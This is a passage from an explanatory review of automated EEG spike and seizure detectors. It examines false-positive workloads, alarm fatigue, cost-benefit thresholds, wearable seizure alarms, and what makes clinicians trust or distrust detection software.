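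But grouping can hide rare spikes. The BESA software forms a group only when it finds at least four similar events, and leaves the rest ungrouped. In Reus's comparison, it missed 12 of the 20 recordings in which the experts had agreed on definite spikes. In eight recordings, it had detected the spikes but left them ungrouped. A reader who skips the ungrouped events saves time but can miss the spikes of patients who have only one or two.

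False positives add much less reading time when the detector looks for seizures. Tosi, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance of a Reduced-Channel Electrographic Seizure Detection Algorithm*, tested two detectors on 60 recordings averaging 67 hours. A widely used program that reads the full set of electrodes made 1.3 false positives a day, and a four-channel program from their own company, Epitel, made 4.8. Checking either program's false positives would take less than three minutes a day. One program in the SzCORE challenge made 29 a day, which would take about 15 minutes to check, and the whole review would still take less than half as long as a full reading.

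The more serious drawback of saving reading time this way is that detectors miss seizures. The two detectors in Epitel's test found on average only 65 and 77 percent of the seizures an expert marked.

### Who checks the false positives?

Detectors often save time for someone other than the person who checks their marks. The REAL-ASE protocol describes a British trial in which 33 adults with epilepsy will wear a two-channel EEG device under the skin for six months. Software will mark possible seizures, and technicians will remove suspected false positives before the treating clinician looks at the data. The clinician will get a weekly summary.

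In an earlier test on nine people, the trial's algorithm had a sensitivity of 89 percent and made 5.5 false positives per 24 hours. At that rate, it will make about 1,000 false marks per participant in six months. To join, participants must have had at least ten seizures a year, and someone at that minimum would have about five during the trial. Technicians would have to discard more than 99 of every 100 marks for that person. At 30 seconds per mark, this would take about eight hours per participant, or 275 hours for all 33. A clinician who sees only the weekly summary might think the software rarely makes mistakes.

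The workload also varies between patients. In *Detecting temporal lobe seizures in ultra long-term subcutaneous EEG*, Remvig, Duun-Henriksen and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm for the same kind of recording on nine people with epilepsy and 12 healthy volunteers. In those with epilepsy, it cut the EEG that a person has to review by 99.6 percent, to about six minutes a day. The median false-positive rate was 2.4 per 24 hours, but individual rates ranged from 2 to 13. A service that staffed for the median would struggle if it had several patients near the upper end.

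Technicians can also discard a real seizure by mistake. REAL-ASE should show how often this affects the counts, because a research team will review the raw EEG to establish the true number of seizures. An ordinary clinic would not have this check unless the clinician opened the full recording.

### The cost of over-reading

A false positive does far more harm if the reader accepts it. The patient may then be diagnosed with epilepsy, take drugs they don't need, and face limits on driving and on their choice of career. The real cause of the attacks, such as fainting or a sleep disorder, may go untreated. Biondi (2022) cites studies in which 4.6 to 30 percent of epilepsy diagnoses were wrong. Kural and colleagues cite an estimate that, among patients who come to epilepsy centres with seizures that drugs have not controlled, one in three do not have epilepsy.

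Mansilla and colleagues, as quoted by MDedge, call over-interpretation of the EEG the most common cause of misdiagnosis. Doctors can also make these mistakes by misjudging a patient's account of an attack.

Human readers often make this mistake without software. *Moving the field forward* cites a survey of 47 neurophysiologists, 38 percent of whom said they frequently came across misread EEGs. It also describes an Indian study that re-examined the earlier EEGs of 101 people and found that readers had mistaken 30 percent of the harmless variants for signs of epilepsy. A second reader can catch some of these errors, as the senior clinicians did in the Liverpool study by Cook and colleagues.

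Detectors might reduce over-reading or increase it. In the hybrid experiment, the experts misread one or two of the 30 patients without epilepsy as positive, compared with eight when they read whole recordings. But they were very experienced and had strict criteria. *Moving the field forward* warns that software could make misreading worse among inexperienced readers, who may treat a mark as a second opinion. At its default setting, Persyst wrongly marked 173 of the Liverpool recordings. If a hurried reader accepted the marks in one in 20 of these, about nine more patients would have a false report of spikes.

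Some evidence comes from radiology. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that software cut mean reading time for brain scans from 179 to 136 seconds. Among inexperienced readers, sensitivity rose from 69 to 100 percent, but specificity fell from 81 to 66 percent. The fall in specificity could be due to chance, and moderately experienced readers did not show it. An aneurysm has a more definite shape than a spike, so EEG readers may respond differently to software.

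An error in an EEG report can affect treatment quickly. *Report-derived interictal epileptiform discharge burden is associated with 7-day antiseizure medication decisions* (2026) links the amount of spike activity described in 216 reports on children to decisions about medication within a week. Children with more spikes may also have been more ill, so the link does not prove that the reports caused the decisions. But the prescribing doctors had not read the EEGs themselves, so they may have had little chance to notice a misread wave.

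A missed spike can also do harm by delaying treatment, but it is often easier to correct, because a doctor who still suspects epilepsy can order another EEG.

### Alarm fatigue

Much of the concern about alarm fatigue from EEG detectors comes from experience with heart and oxygen monitors, whose frequent false alarms are a familiar problem in hospitals. ANSeR's developers chose a cautious threshold to prevent alarm fatigue, but this doesn't show how common it is with EEG detectors.

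There is little direct evidence from EEG wards on how staff respond to false alarms. Reus and colleagues mention that nurses on their unit commonly stop responding to absences (brief lapses of awareness) once a patient has had more than ten. In one patient with 58 absences, the nurses recorded 16. This shows that staff respond less when events become very frequent. But these were real seizures, and it was reasonable not to attend to every one, so the example is only weak evidence of how staff would react to alarms that are usually wrong.

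The likely workload is easier to estimate. The unit has eight beds, with three nurses watching the patients by day and two by night. The detectors in the Philadelphia study made about 14 false alarms per patient per 24 hours. If every bed were full, that would be 112 a day, or one about every 13 minutes. If a nurse spent two minutes on each, they would take up nearly four hours of nursing time a day. At the two rates in Epitel's test, the same unit would have 10 or 38 false alarms a day.

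Wearable alarms produce fewer false alarms. *Ambulatory seizure detection* (Bernini, Dan and Ryvlin, 2024) reports 0.1 to 1.2 per day for wrist and arm sensors, with a sensitivity above 90 percent. These figures are for convulsive seizures, which the sensors detect through movement, pulse or sweating. They don't apply to EEG alarms for seizures with few outward signs, and a nurse would also find those seizures harder to confirm at the bedside.

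A hospital could have an EEG technologist check each alert before it reaches a nurse, much as the technicians do in REAL-ASE, but only when a technologist is on duty. *Lack of Continuous Video EEG Surveillance Results in Delayed Event Reporting* (Selioutski, Auinger and colleagues) describes an academic hospital where, in January 2017, technologists watched the recordings live only during the night shift. With that staffing, daytime alerts would have gone to the nurses unchecked.

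## What sensitivity and false-alarm rate would each use require?

Before using a detector, a hospital has to decide how many missed events and false alarms it can accept. Surveys and research papers give figures for both, but their limits on false alarms range from one a month to about 21 a day.

### What clinicians and families ask for

Wong, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *EEG based automated seizure detection*, surveyed medical professionals who manage epilepsy, and most respondents set the minimum sensitivity at 80 percent. Published detectors usually seem to reach this level, but according to Wong and colleagues, replication studies often fall short of it. In the SzCORE challenge, the winning program found only 37 percent of the seizures. A minimum sensitivity is also of little use without a limit on false positives, because almost any detector can reach 80 percent if its threshold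 is low enough.

*Automated non-EEG based seizure detection* (2016) surveyed 20 children and young adults with epilepsy, 114 caregivers and 21 doctors about both missed seizures and false alarms from devices that do not use EEG. Most patients and caregivers wanted the device to detect every seizure. On average they accepted one false alarm per seizure, or one a week if the patient was seizure-free. The doctors accepted 90 percent sensitivity, with false alarms ranging from one a month to two a week depending on how often the patient had seizures.

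Reviews of wearable devices still use figures like these. *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* reports that patients want a sensitivity of over 90 percent. *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management*, from 2026, gives the same figure and adds that the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on seizure frequency. These figures mostly describe what people want from a device at home. They don't measure how many extra false alarms people would accept to catch one more seizure, which a hospital needs to know to set a threshold.

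### Where do the published limits come from?

Developers often measure their detectors against a fixed false-alarm limit. Rehman and Mun call 0.5 false alarms per day the consensus clinical limit, but cite no guideline or survey. *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices* (Ingolfsson, Benatti and colleagues, 2024) says that one a day is "typically considered acceptable". The preprint *Clinical-Grade EEG Seizure Detection Achieving 93.9% Precision* claims that 0.89 per hour, or about 21 a day, meets "stringent clinical deployment requirements".

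The preprint's precision of 93.9 percent almost certainly refers to short windows of EEG, not to alarms, so it makes the rate of 0.89 false alarms an hour look better than it is. If it referred to alarms, the system would have to make nearly 14 correct detections an hour, but the Boston recordings used in the test contain only 198 seizures in total.

Human performance on a difficult task is a poor guide to what patients need. *Deep Architectures for Automated Seizure Detection in Scalp EEGs* (2017) puts human readers at 65 percent sensitivity with 12 false alarms per 24 hours, which would fail the 80 percent minimum sensitivity in the survey by Wong and colleagues. The developers' own network managed about 31 percent sensitivity with 7 false alarms per 24 hours, and they concluded that it did not yet meet clinicians' needs.

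| Source | False alarms per patient per 24 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated non-EEG based seizure detection* | 0.03–0.3 | Answers from 21 doctors |
| Rehman and Mun | 0.5 | Described as a consensus |
| Ingolfsson and colleagues | 1 | Described as typically acceptable for wearable EEG |
| *Deep Architectures for Automated Seizure Detection in Scalp EEGs* | 12 | Human performance |
| *Clinical-Grade EEG Seizure Detection Achieving 93.9% Precision* | 21 | The developers' claim |

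Rehman and Mun cite evidence that too many alarms are dangerous. In studies of ordinary bedside monitors, 72 to 99 percent of alarms were false or irrelevant, and staff silenced or ignored them. This is a good reason to limit false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 0.5 a day rather than 0.2 or 2. To support a particular number, researchers would have to run detectors at different false-alarm rates and record how staff responded.

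On an eight-bed unit like the one at SEIN, a rate of 0.5 false alarms per patient per day would mean four a day, while 0.89 per patient per hour would mean one about every eight minutes.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and benefits

A hospital can instead work out a threshold from the consequences of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a possible event is real, given the EEG so far. Let *B* be the benefit of an alert for a real event, compared with no alert, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. The expected gain from alerting is

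*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

The detector should alert when this is positive, which means when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*

The left side is the odds that the event is real. Only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a missed seizure. In terms of probability, the rule is *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). The 10 percent threshold in the example from Van Calster and colleagues corresponds to a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1 to 9.

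Suppose a detector marks seizures for a specialist to review the next day. A false mark takes the specialist 30 seconds to review, and the hospital is willing to spend 30 minutes of the specialist's time to find one more seizure. The ratio is 1 to 60, so the detector should mark any event with more than a 1.6 percent probability of being a seizure.

Suppose doctors would give an anaesthetic on the strength of an alert, before anyone has read the EEG. If they judge the harm of a needless anaesthetic to be half the benefit of a necessary one, the ratio is 1 to 2 and the threshold is 33 percent, about 20 times higher. On the earlier estimates for version 8 of Clarity, 27 percent of alerts are right where 2 percent of patients have status epilepticus, which is too few to justify the anaesthetic. Where doctors already put the chance at 30 percent, 89 percent of alerts are right, which is enough.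 For a first dose of benzodiazepine, doctors might put the harm at a tenth of the benefit. The threshold would then be 9 percent, and an alert would justify the dose in both groups. All these ratios are illustrative, and doctors may reasonably choose others.

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) makes the general point that screening can tolerate more false positives than a system that triggers interventions. This is right when the intervention is risky. If an alert only prompts a neurologist to check the EEG, a false alarm takes a few minutes of their time and the threshold can be low. A bedside system could therefore use a low threshold to call a neurologist and a much higher one to suggest treatment before the neurologist responds.

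The rule also explains why the doctors in the 2016 survey tied their answer to seizure frequency. Over a whole recording, the alerts do more good than harm only if

false alarms per day < sensitivity × seizures per day × *B* / *C*

The daily limit on false marks depends on how often the patient has seizures. With 80 percent sensitivity and the marking example's ratio of 60 false marks per detected seizure, the limit is 96 a day for a patient with two seizures a day and about 5 for a patient with one every ten days. Reading time lowers the first patient's limit, because at 78 marks a day, by the earlier break-even estimate, reading the full recording becomes quicker than checking the marks.

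The average number of false positives per detected seizure can still hide a bad threshold. The three versions of S4Seizure in the SzCORE challenge differed only in their thresholds, and the most sensitive one made about 11 false positives for each seizure it found. But compared with the middle version, it raised sensitivity by only 7 percentage points and added about 6 false positives a day. With roughly two seizures a day per patient, that is about 40 more false positives for each extra seizure found. A hospital willing to accept 60 false positives per extra seizure should still choose the most sensitive version, and one willing to accept only 20 should choose the middle one.

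### Why a chosen threshold may not hold

The rule needs reliable probabilities, and their reliability can vary from patient to patient. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026), a study of warnings issued before seizures begin, set a threshold to give one false alarm an hour, but the rate averaged 1.25 an hour on new patients. A hospital would need to check the rate on its own recordings before relying on it.

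The best threshold for a detector also depends on what it is used for. *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* found that a threshold of 0.8 was best for separating babies with seizures from babies without them, 0.5 or 0.6 for supporting decisions about medication, and 0.4 for counting seizures. Separating the babies favours a high threshold because one false detection is enough to put a baby without seizures in the wrong group, whereas one extra detection barely changes a count of 30 seizures.

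The simple rule also omits the harm that false alarms do by leading staff to ignore later alerts. If staff respond to 90 percent of the alerts from a detector with 80 percent sensitivity, they reach 72 percent of the seizures. If a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 90 percent but the extra false alarms reduce the response to 60 percent of alerts, staff reach only 54 percent of the seizures.

### What wearable alarms can and cannot teach

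Wearable detectors of convulsive seizures are the only kind of seizure alarm with a professional guideline. In *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence on behalf of two international societies. They gave most weight to "phase 3" studies, which are prospective, multicentre studies that fix the algorithm and its threshold in advance and detect seizures in real time. In the three studies that qualified, the devices detected 90 to 96 percent of convulsive seizures, with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms per 24 hours. The limit of 0.5 a day that Rehman and Mun call a consensus falls within that range, so it may come from what wearables achieved.

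The guideline recommends these devices for people with convulsive seizures when there are serious safety concerns, especially those who sleep alone but have someone who can reach them within five minutes. It does not recommend them for other seizure types. Both recommendations are conditional, and neither includes a maximum false-alarm rate.

The case for an alarm is that convulsions can be dangerous. Beniczky and colleagues cite a 67-fold higher risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) in people who have at least one convulsion a year and do not share a bedroom. Because the danger is so great, the cost-benefit rule favours alerting even when a seizure is unlikely.

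Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors*, simulated thousands of patients to estimate the sensitivity and false-alarm rate that five uses would require. Preventing injuries, preventing SUDEP and treating clusters of seizures all required high sensitivity, but the false-alarm rate made little difference. For the first two uses, this result follows largely from the assumptions that every detection prevented the injury or death and that false alarms never led anyone to take the device off or ignore it. Goldenholz and colleagues acknowledge that users' tolerance would limit the acceptable false-alarm rate in practice.

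Their own figures show how much the false-alarm rate could matter. They put the SUDEP rate at 18 per 1,000 patient-years for people with three or more convulsions a year. A device with one false alarm every 12 days would produce about 1,700 false alarms for each such death, and one with two a day would produce about 40,000. Many families would accept the first figure to save a life, but the second would mean many nights of disturbed sleep. The American Epilepsy Society's *Position Statement on Noninvasive Seizure Detection/Alerting Devices* (2026) also stresses that the alarms have not been proven to save lives. The statement, issued with two patient organisations, supports validated devices, sets no numerical limit and advises families to reassess after a trial period.

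When doctors in the simulation adjusted medication every three months, a wide range of devices did about as well as patients' own reports. Using a device's count led to fewer seizures as long as the device made no more than one false alarm a day, but it also led to more medication. The doctors subtracted the expected number of false alarms from each count. At one a day, they would subtract about 90 every three months, but the actual number would vary by about 9 in either direction by chance. That variation would hide a patient's improvement from six seizures to three.

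Recent trials report very different false-alarm rates. Krauss and colleagues tested EpiWatch, a smartwatch app, on 242 people at six monitoring units, according to HealthDay's *EpiWatch app has high sensitivity for detecting tonic clonic seizures* (2026). The app found 46 of 47 convulsive seizures and made 56 false alarms, or one every 12.4 days. MedLink Neurology's *Smartwatch app detects seizures with low rate of false alarms* (2026) gives the full results. The conference abstract *High accuracy for detecting tonic clonic seizures* classes 20 of the 56 false alarms as other seizures with visible movement, which a caregiver might well want to know about.

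Nearly half of the app's alerts in hospital were correct. At the same false-alarm rate, a person at home who has one convulsion every three months would get about seven false alarms for each correct alert, so about 12 percent of alerts would be correct. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* gives a similar figure, about 15 percent, for the Embrace2 wristband.

Other devices do worse. A meta-analysis cited in *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* found 91 percent sensitivity for convulsive seizures, with 2.1 false alarms per 24 hours. The false-alarm rate can also change with the patients. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* reported 0.83 false alarms a day, compared with 0.2 in an earlier study of the same sensors, and suggests that longer recordings and a larger share of active children explain the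 increase. The rate also varies with the time of day. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, 30 percent of the false alarms between 7 p.m. and 9 a.m. came after 6 a.m., although those three hours make up 21 percent of the period. A stricter threshold after waking might remove some of them.

Wearables are also beginning to detect seizures without convulsions. Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues tested a heart monitor in a phase 3 study, *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (2025). The monitor detected 38 of 42 seizures, including 83 percent of the non-convulsive ones, with a median of 1.1 false alarms a day and a mean of 2.5. These results apply only to 17 of the 36 patients who had seizures, those whose first seizure raised their heart rate by more than 50 beats a minute. In the daytime, an alarm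 started a short memory and arithmetic test on the phone, which patients who were not having a seizure could use to cancel the alarm. This removed all the false alarms in those tested.

EEG researchers can copy the phase 3 design, the separate reporting of day and night, and the requirement that somebody can act on an alarm in time. But they need to set their own sensitivity and false-alarm targets, because seizures without outward signs are harder to confirm at the bedside than convulsions, an unconscious patient can't cancel a false alarm on a phone, and the benefit of treating a brief EEG seizure is less certain.

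### Requirements by use

The same rule applies in reverse to clearing recordings. The software should clear an EEG only when the chance that it contains spikes is low enough. If a hospital would have experts read 50 unnecessary EEGs, about 11 hours of work, to avoid missing one with spikes, the software should clear only recordings with a probability below 2 percent. Persyst's default setting in Liverpool would not meet this limit, since 3.7 percent of the recordings it left unmarked contained spikes. At the high setting, 1 of 125 unmarked recordings (0.8 percent) contained spikes, but with so few recordings the true figure could be as high as 4.4 percent. A hospital willing to read only 20 unnecessary EEGs would set the limit at 4.8 percent and could accept the default.

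The requirement for marking also depends on the task. According to *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, counting seizures may need high sensitivity, but sensitivity matters less when deciding which parts of an EEG to read first.

| Use | Error that matters most | Level the sources support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, with the whole recording also read | False positives, which add reading time | None | How many marks readers will check before they ignore them |
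| Marking, with only the marks read | Misses | 80% sensitivity for seizures, from the survey by Wong and colleagues | A minimum for spikes; a limit on false positives beyond the break-even point |
| Counting seizures | Both, since each distorts the count | At most one false alarm a day, in the simulation by Goldenholz and colleagues | A level for EEG in patients with few seizures |
| Clearing recordings | Misses | None | The share of cleared recordings that may contain spikes |
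| Live EEG alert that calls a nurse or reader | Misses, until false alarms make staff stop responding | None; proposed limits run from 0.5 to 21 false alarms per patient per day | The rate at which staff stop responding |
| Live EEG alert that starts treatment | False alarms if the treatment is risky, misses if it is fairly safe | No number; Luo and colleagues want confirmation before an anaesthetic at intermediate seizure burdens | The PPV that justifies treating before anyone reads the EEG |
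| Wearable alarm for convulsions | Misses | 90–96% sensitivity with 0.2–0.67 false alarms a day, achieved in the studies that Beniczky and colleagues rated highest | Whether alarms prevent deaths |

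## What makes clinicians trust or distrust a detector?

Even a detector that meets every requirement for its use helps patients only if clinicians act on its correct marks and reject its wrong ones. Researchers have worked on detectors for decades, but epilepsy monitoring units have not adopted them as standard practice.

### Interviews at a Dutch epilepsy centre

To find out why, Reus interviewed 22 people at SEIN, which was planning to introduce the software, and published the results in 2023. Nine were technicians, who read the recordings from beginning to end. Five were neurologists or physician assistants in the EEG department, and eight were outpatient neurologists who receive the finished reports. The interviews yielded 14 barriers to using the software and 14 "enablers", which are reasons to expect that staff would accept it:

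| Who raised it | Barriers | Enablers |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | Satisfaction with the current way of reading; fear of missing seizures or other important findings | Need for faster work; software could provide it; medicine has to adopt machine learning; willingness to try; software can count spikes and seizures |
| Technicians and EEG department doctors or assistants | Software sometimes malfunctions | Reading takes a long time now; most staff have a positive attitude; trend displays are useful |
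| Technicians only | Too many false positives; worse than human experts; works only on a normal background; can only supplement reading; earlier disappointment with seizure detection; colleagues may refuse to try it; trainees would learn less; fear of losing reading skill; fear of losing jobs | Trust may grow; talks and discussion increase willingness; software can show subtle changes over time |
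| EEG department doctors or assistants only | Technicians would need a lot of training | Technicians could learn new skills |
| Outpatient neurologists only | Fear of missing abnormalities other than spikes and seizures | Trust in colleagues to use the software only if it works; preference for software if results come sooner |

Lack of trust was the most prominent barrier, especially over seizure detection and false positives. The technicians mainly feared that the software would miss seizures. One pointed out that patients don't always report their seizures and nurses can overlook them, so somebody has to read the EEG. For spikes, the technicians worried more about false positives. One said that a reader can get "confused or insecure" when the software marks a spike.

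Technicians raised 12 of the 14 barriers, compared with four for the EEG department's doctors and assistants and three for the outpatient neurologists. This is understandable, since the software would affect technicians' work most. They would have to check its marks, and some feared for their jobs, although one of these became more open to the software after discussing it with colleagues. The outpatient neurologists would never see a false mark, and most supported the software if it shortened waiting times.

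The distrust rested on little experience, as most of the 22 had never used a detector. Those who had used seizure detection were disappointed, while users of spike detection liked the display but complained that muscle activity set off the detector. All three groups were satisfied with human reading, and one technician didn't think the team missed anything important. But in an earlier test at the same centre, Persyst found a seizure that a technician had missed, which gives some reason to doubt this.

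The staff at SEIN were more concerned about what the software would miss and how often it would be wrong than about how it reaches its conclusions. None of the 14 barriers was that they could not see how it does this, though people who had used it more might have raised other objections. Reviews often give this lack of transparency as a main cause of distrust. Wang and colleagues, for example, argue that the "black-box" characteristics of neural networks limit clinicians' trust in the results.

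The interviews probably overstate how willing staff are to use the software. About half of those invited agreed to take part, and they first attended a presentation on the software and how the centre proposed to use it. Seventeen of the 22 participants knew Reus, who conducted the interviews and was researching the software. All the technicians said they would try it, but some expected colleagues to hesitate.

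Reus concludes that reading favourable papers does not create enough trust and recommends that hospitals:

- read recordings both by eye and with the software at first, so that staff can see how it performs;
- use it selectively, and keep to ordinary reading for children's EEGs and short tonic seizures, where it is less reliable;
- explain to technicians that they would still read EEGs, though for shorter periods, and train them in new skills such as trend analysis;
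- hold regular meetings with feedback, and keep outpatient neurologists informed;
- measure the time and money saved afterwards, and ask users again what they think.

### Trust is not the same as good use

These recommendations would probably make staff more willing to use a detector, but that is only useful if the detector performs well enough to justify it. Readers rely on the software appropriately when they follow it where it is right and override its errors. A reader who distrusts it may reject correct marks, while one who trusts it may accept false marks or stop looking where it has marked nothing.

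Some EEG evidence suggests that clinicians under-rely on detectors. In the hybrid-reading experiment by Kural and colleagues, experts rejected Persyst's marks on real spikes in seven patients with epilepsy. They may have done so because they had to apply strict criteria rather than out of distrust. They were also good at rejecting false marks.

Evidence of over-reliance in EEG is weaker. In the newborn trial, staff with ANSeR wrongly classified somewhat more babies as having seizures than staff without it. Staff may sometimes have followed false alarms, but the difference could also be due to chance. Neither study tested whether readers overlook a spike or seizure because the software has not marked it.

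Breast screening offers better evidence on that question. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to interpret mammograms without software and then, six weeks later, with a commercial detector. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases. Where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the software and 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. But where the software had marked something harmless, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent.

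The readers therefore resisted false prompts but were too easily reassured when there was no prompt. The test had only ten readers, and the software made wrong suggestions in 28 of the 60 cases, many more than in a normal clinic. But if EEG readers behave similarly, reading the whole recording is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a reader who has seen the marks may search the unmarked pages less carefully. A hospital could reduce this risk by having readers finish their own search before the marks appear, although the marks would then save little time.

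Inexperienced readers may also lack the confidence to override an automatic reading. McLaren, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The future of EEG education in the era of artificial intelligence*, describe this risk with electrocardiograms and expect the same problem in EEG unless training improves.

### An experiment on intensive-care EEG

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of EEG reading with and without software. Its network, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts intensive-care EEG into the same six classes as SPaRCNet: seizures, four rhythmic or periodic patterns, and everything else. The eight people who completed the experiment were not EEG experts, and included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties.

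Each person classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. The help consisted of a similar EEG from the training data and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class. Mean accuracy was 71 percent with help and 47 percent without. With help, readers recognised 65 percent of the seizures instead of 45 percent, and mistook 10 percent of periodic discharges on both sides of the brain for seizures instead of 22 percent. Decisions took about 32 seconds with help, compared with 25 without.

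In the 2022 preprint by Barnett and colleagues, all eight readers improved with help, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Practice can't explain most of the improvement, because the three readers who had help in the first session still gained 20 points on average, compared with 27 for the five who had it in the second.

The conditions favoured the software, though, because the team chose samples on which experts largely agreed and made each class equally common. Seizures were much harder for the network to pick out in the full set of test recordings. There, the area under its curve of PPV against sensitivity was only 0.25 for seizures, which means that, averaged over the possible thresholds, only about a quarter of its seizure labels were correct. The experiment shows that non-experts benefit from suggestions that are usually right, but not whether they would notice the wrong ones, which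 would be more common on a ward.

The study also cannot show whether the similar EEG helped, because no group saw the probabilities without it. Readers could have ignored the example and chosen the program's most probable answer. According to a Duke University press release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), the readers also outperformed people who used a similar black-box program in an earlier study. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the two studies may have differed in their readers and samples.

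Cynthia Rudin, a senior author, stresses in the press release that the interpretable network, ProtoPMed-EEG, was also more accurate than the black-box network, SPaRCNet. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet. But ProtoPMed-EEG analyses 50 seconds of EEG at a time, while SPaRCNet was designed for 10, so the extra context may account for the small difference.

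The readers' comments are inconclusive. One wrote that the probabilities were useful, and another thought that the software struggled most with finding a comparable EEG.

The readers' confidence rose more clearly than their skill. All seven who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the session with the software's help, while only three felt this after the session without it. The three readers who had help first averaged 49 percent when they worked without it two weeks later, compared with 46 percent for the five who had not yet had help. The comparison is rough because there were so few readers, but it gives little sign that they had learned much from the software.

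### Does it help to see similar EEGs?

A newer program, ProtoEEG-kNN, applies the same idea to spikes. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, designed it to justify each result by showing past EEGs that resemble the new one. It works as follows:

1. A network based on SpikeNet1 turns one second of EEG into a set of learned features for each channel.
2. The program compares these features with those of all 12,411 training samples. It also compares the range and variance of the voltage and the mix of frequencies, and gives more weight to the channels that seem to contain a spike.
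3. It picks the ten most similar samples. Eight experts had voted on each of these, and the average share who saw a spike becomes the program's result.

If all eight experts saw a spike in six of the ten matches, and two of the eight saw one in each of the other four, the result is 0.7. The reader can look at the matches and at a map of the channels that counted most, and may decide that the new wave is a blink.

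ProtoEEG-kNN was right 81 percent of the time by majority vote on 1,937 samples from other patients, compared with 77 percent for SpikeNet1. Its explanations are also faithful, because the result is the average of the matches that the reader sees. But the reader can't see why the network rates two EEGs as similar, a limitation that Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge in their own system.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the matches look right to experts. Four neurologists and a trainee specialist ranked four possible matches for each of 100 EEGs, without knowing where the matches came from. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first 47 percent of the time, the best competing method's 37 percent, and a random sample with the same label 10 percent. This shows that the experts found the matches plausible, but they did not diagnose anything, so the study did not test whether the matches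 improved their reading. All 100 EEGs contained fairly clear spikes, whereas readers most need help with harmless waves that resemble spikes.

In another test, the team removed the channel weights and the measured features. Accuracy stayed at 81 percent, but the matches looked less similar. A program's matches can therefore become more convincing without its answers becoming more accurate, and a reader persuaded by a good match may trust a wrong result.

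Researchers could test whether explanations improve accuracy or only confidence by giving some readers the probability alone and others the probability with similar EEGs, and including some wrong suggestions. *Painting the black box white* (2022), an experiment on heart traces, used part of this design. The researchers gave 44 cardiology residents and specialists explanations that supposedly came from software. A cardiologist had written them, and 40 percent were wrong or not fully relevant. The participants rated their trust in such software before and after seeing the explanations. If EEG readers trusted a detector as much after poor explanations as after good ones, the explanations would be adding confidence without improving judgement.

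People can sometimes combine their judgement with software's and do better than either alone. *EpiScreen* (2026) tested a language model that looks for epilepsy in written health records, not in EEGs. On 300 cases, the model alone was right 81 percent of the time. When doctors saw its answer with the most influential sentences highlighted, residents improved from 79 to 88 percent and senior doctors from 82 to 89 percent. Copying every answer would have given them 81 percent, so they must have corrected some of the model's mistakes. But a highlighted sentence is easier to check than an EEG wave, and the study didn't test the model's answer without the highlights.

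An explanation can also be audible. Gomez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG*, combined software with audio so that nurses and doctors without EEG training could listen for newborn seizures and judge the signal for themselves.

### Will readers lose their skill?

Hybrid reading depends on people who can recognise when a detector's mark is wrong. Some technicians at SEIN feared they would lose this ability if they read only short stretches of EEG, as the centre's sampling method would require. One technician told Reus that people can't learn what is abnormal from "half an EEG page".

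McLaren and colleagues also want well-trained readers, but they see an advantage in letting trainees skip the scrolling and concentrate on stretches that software has flagged. Trainees would see many more abnormalities but less ordinary EEG, and they need to know its harmless variants to avoid over-reading. A sensible compromise would be to have trainees read a set of complete recordings without software and to test them regularly on cases where the software is wrong.

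Neither the technicians nor McLaren's group report any data on whether using detectors erodes skill. But many EEG readers have limited skill to begin with. According to McLaren and colleagues, many neurologists finish their training without confidence in reading EEGs, and general neurologists with no extra EEG training interpret a large share of recordings. For these readers, software might do more good than harm even if it slowed their learning.

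Experts will still be needed for rare findings. Nascimento and Westover (2026), in *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence*, cite a list of 68 essential EEG findings and estimate that current programs handle at most a handful. Unusual seizures and the artifacts that resemble them are rare in training data, so software is least reliable on the cases that readers also have the least practice with.

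### What else could earn trust?

The most direct way for a hospital to find out how much to trust a detector is to test it locally. The parallel reading that Reus recommends would work, but only if somebody reads the whole recording without seeing the detector's marks. Otherwise staff will notice every false positive but few of the events the detector missed, and their trust will depend mostly on how much the false positives annoy them.

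A few weeks of experience will also reveal little about rare errors. To show that the software causes an important miss in fewer than 1 percent of recordings, a hospital would need about 370 consecutive recordings without such a miss. If 11 percent contained spikes, as in Liverpool, only about 41 of them would test whether the software finds spikes. Even if it missed none of those 41, its true miss rate in recordings with spikes could be almost 9 percent.

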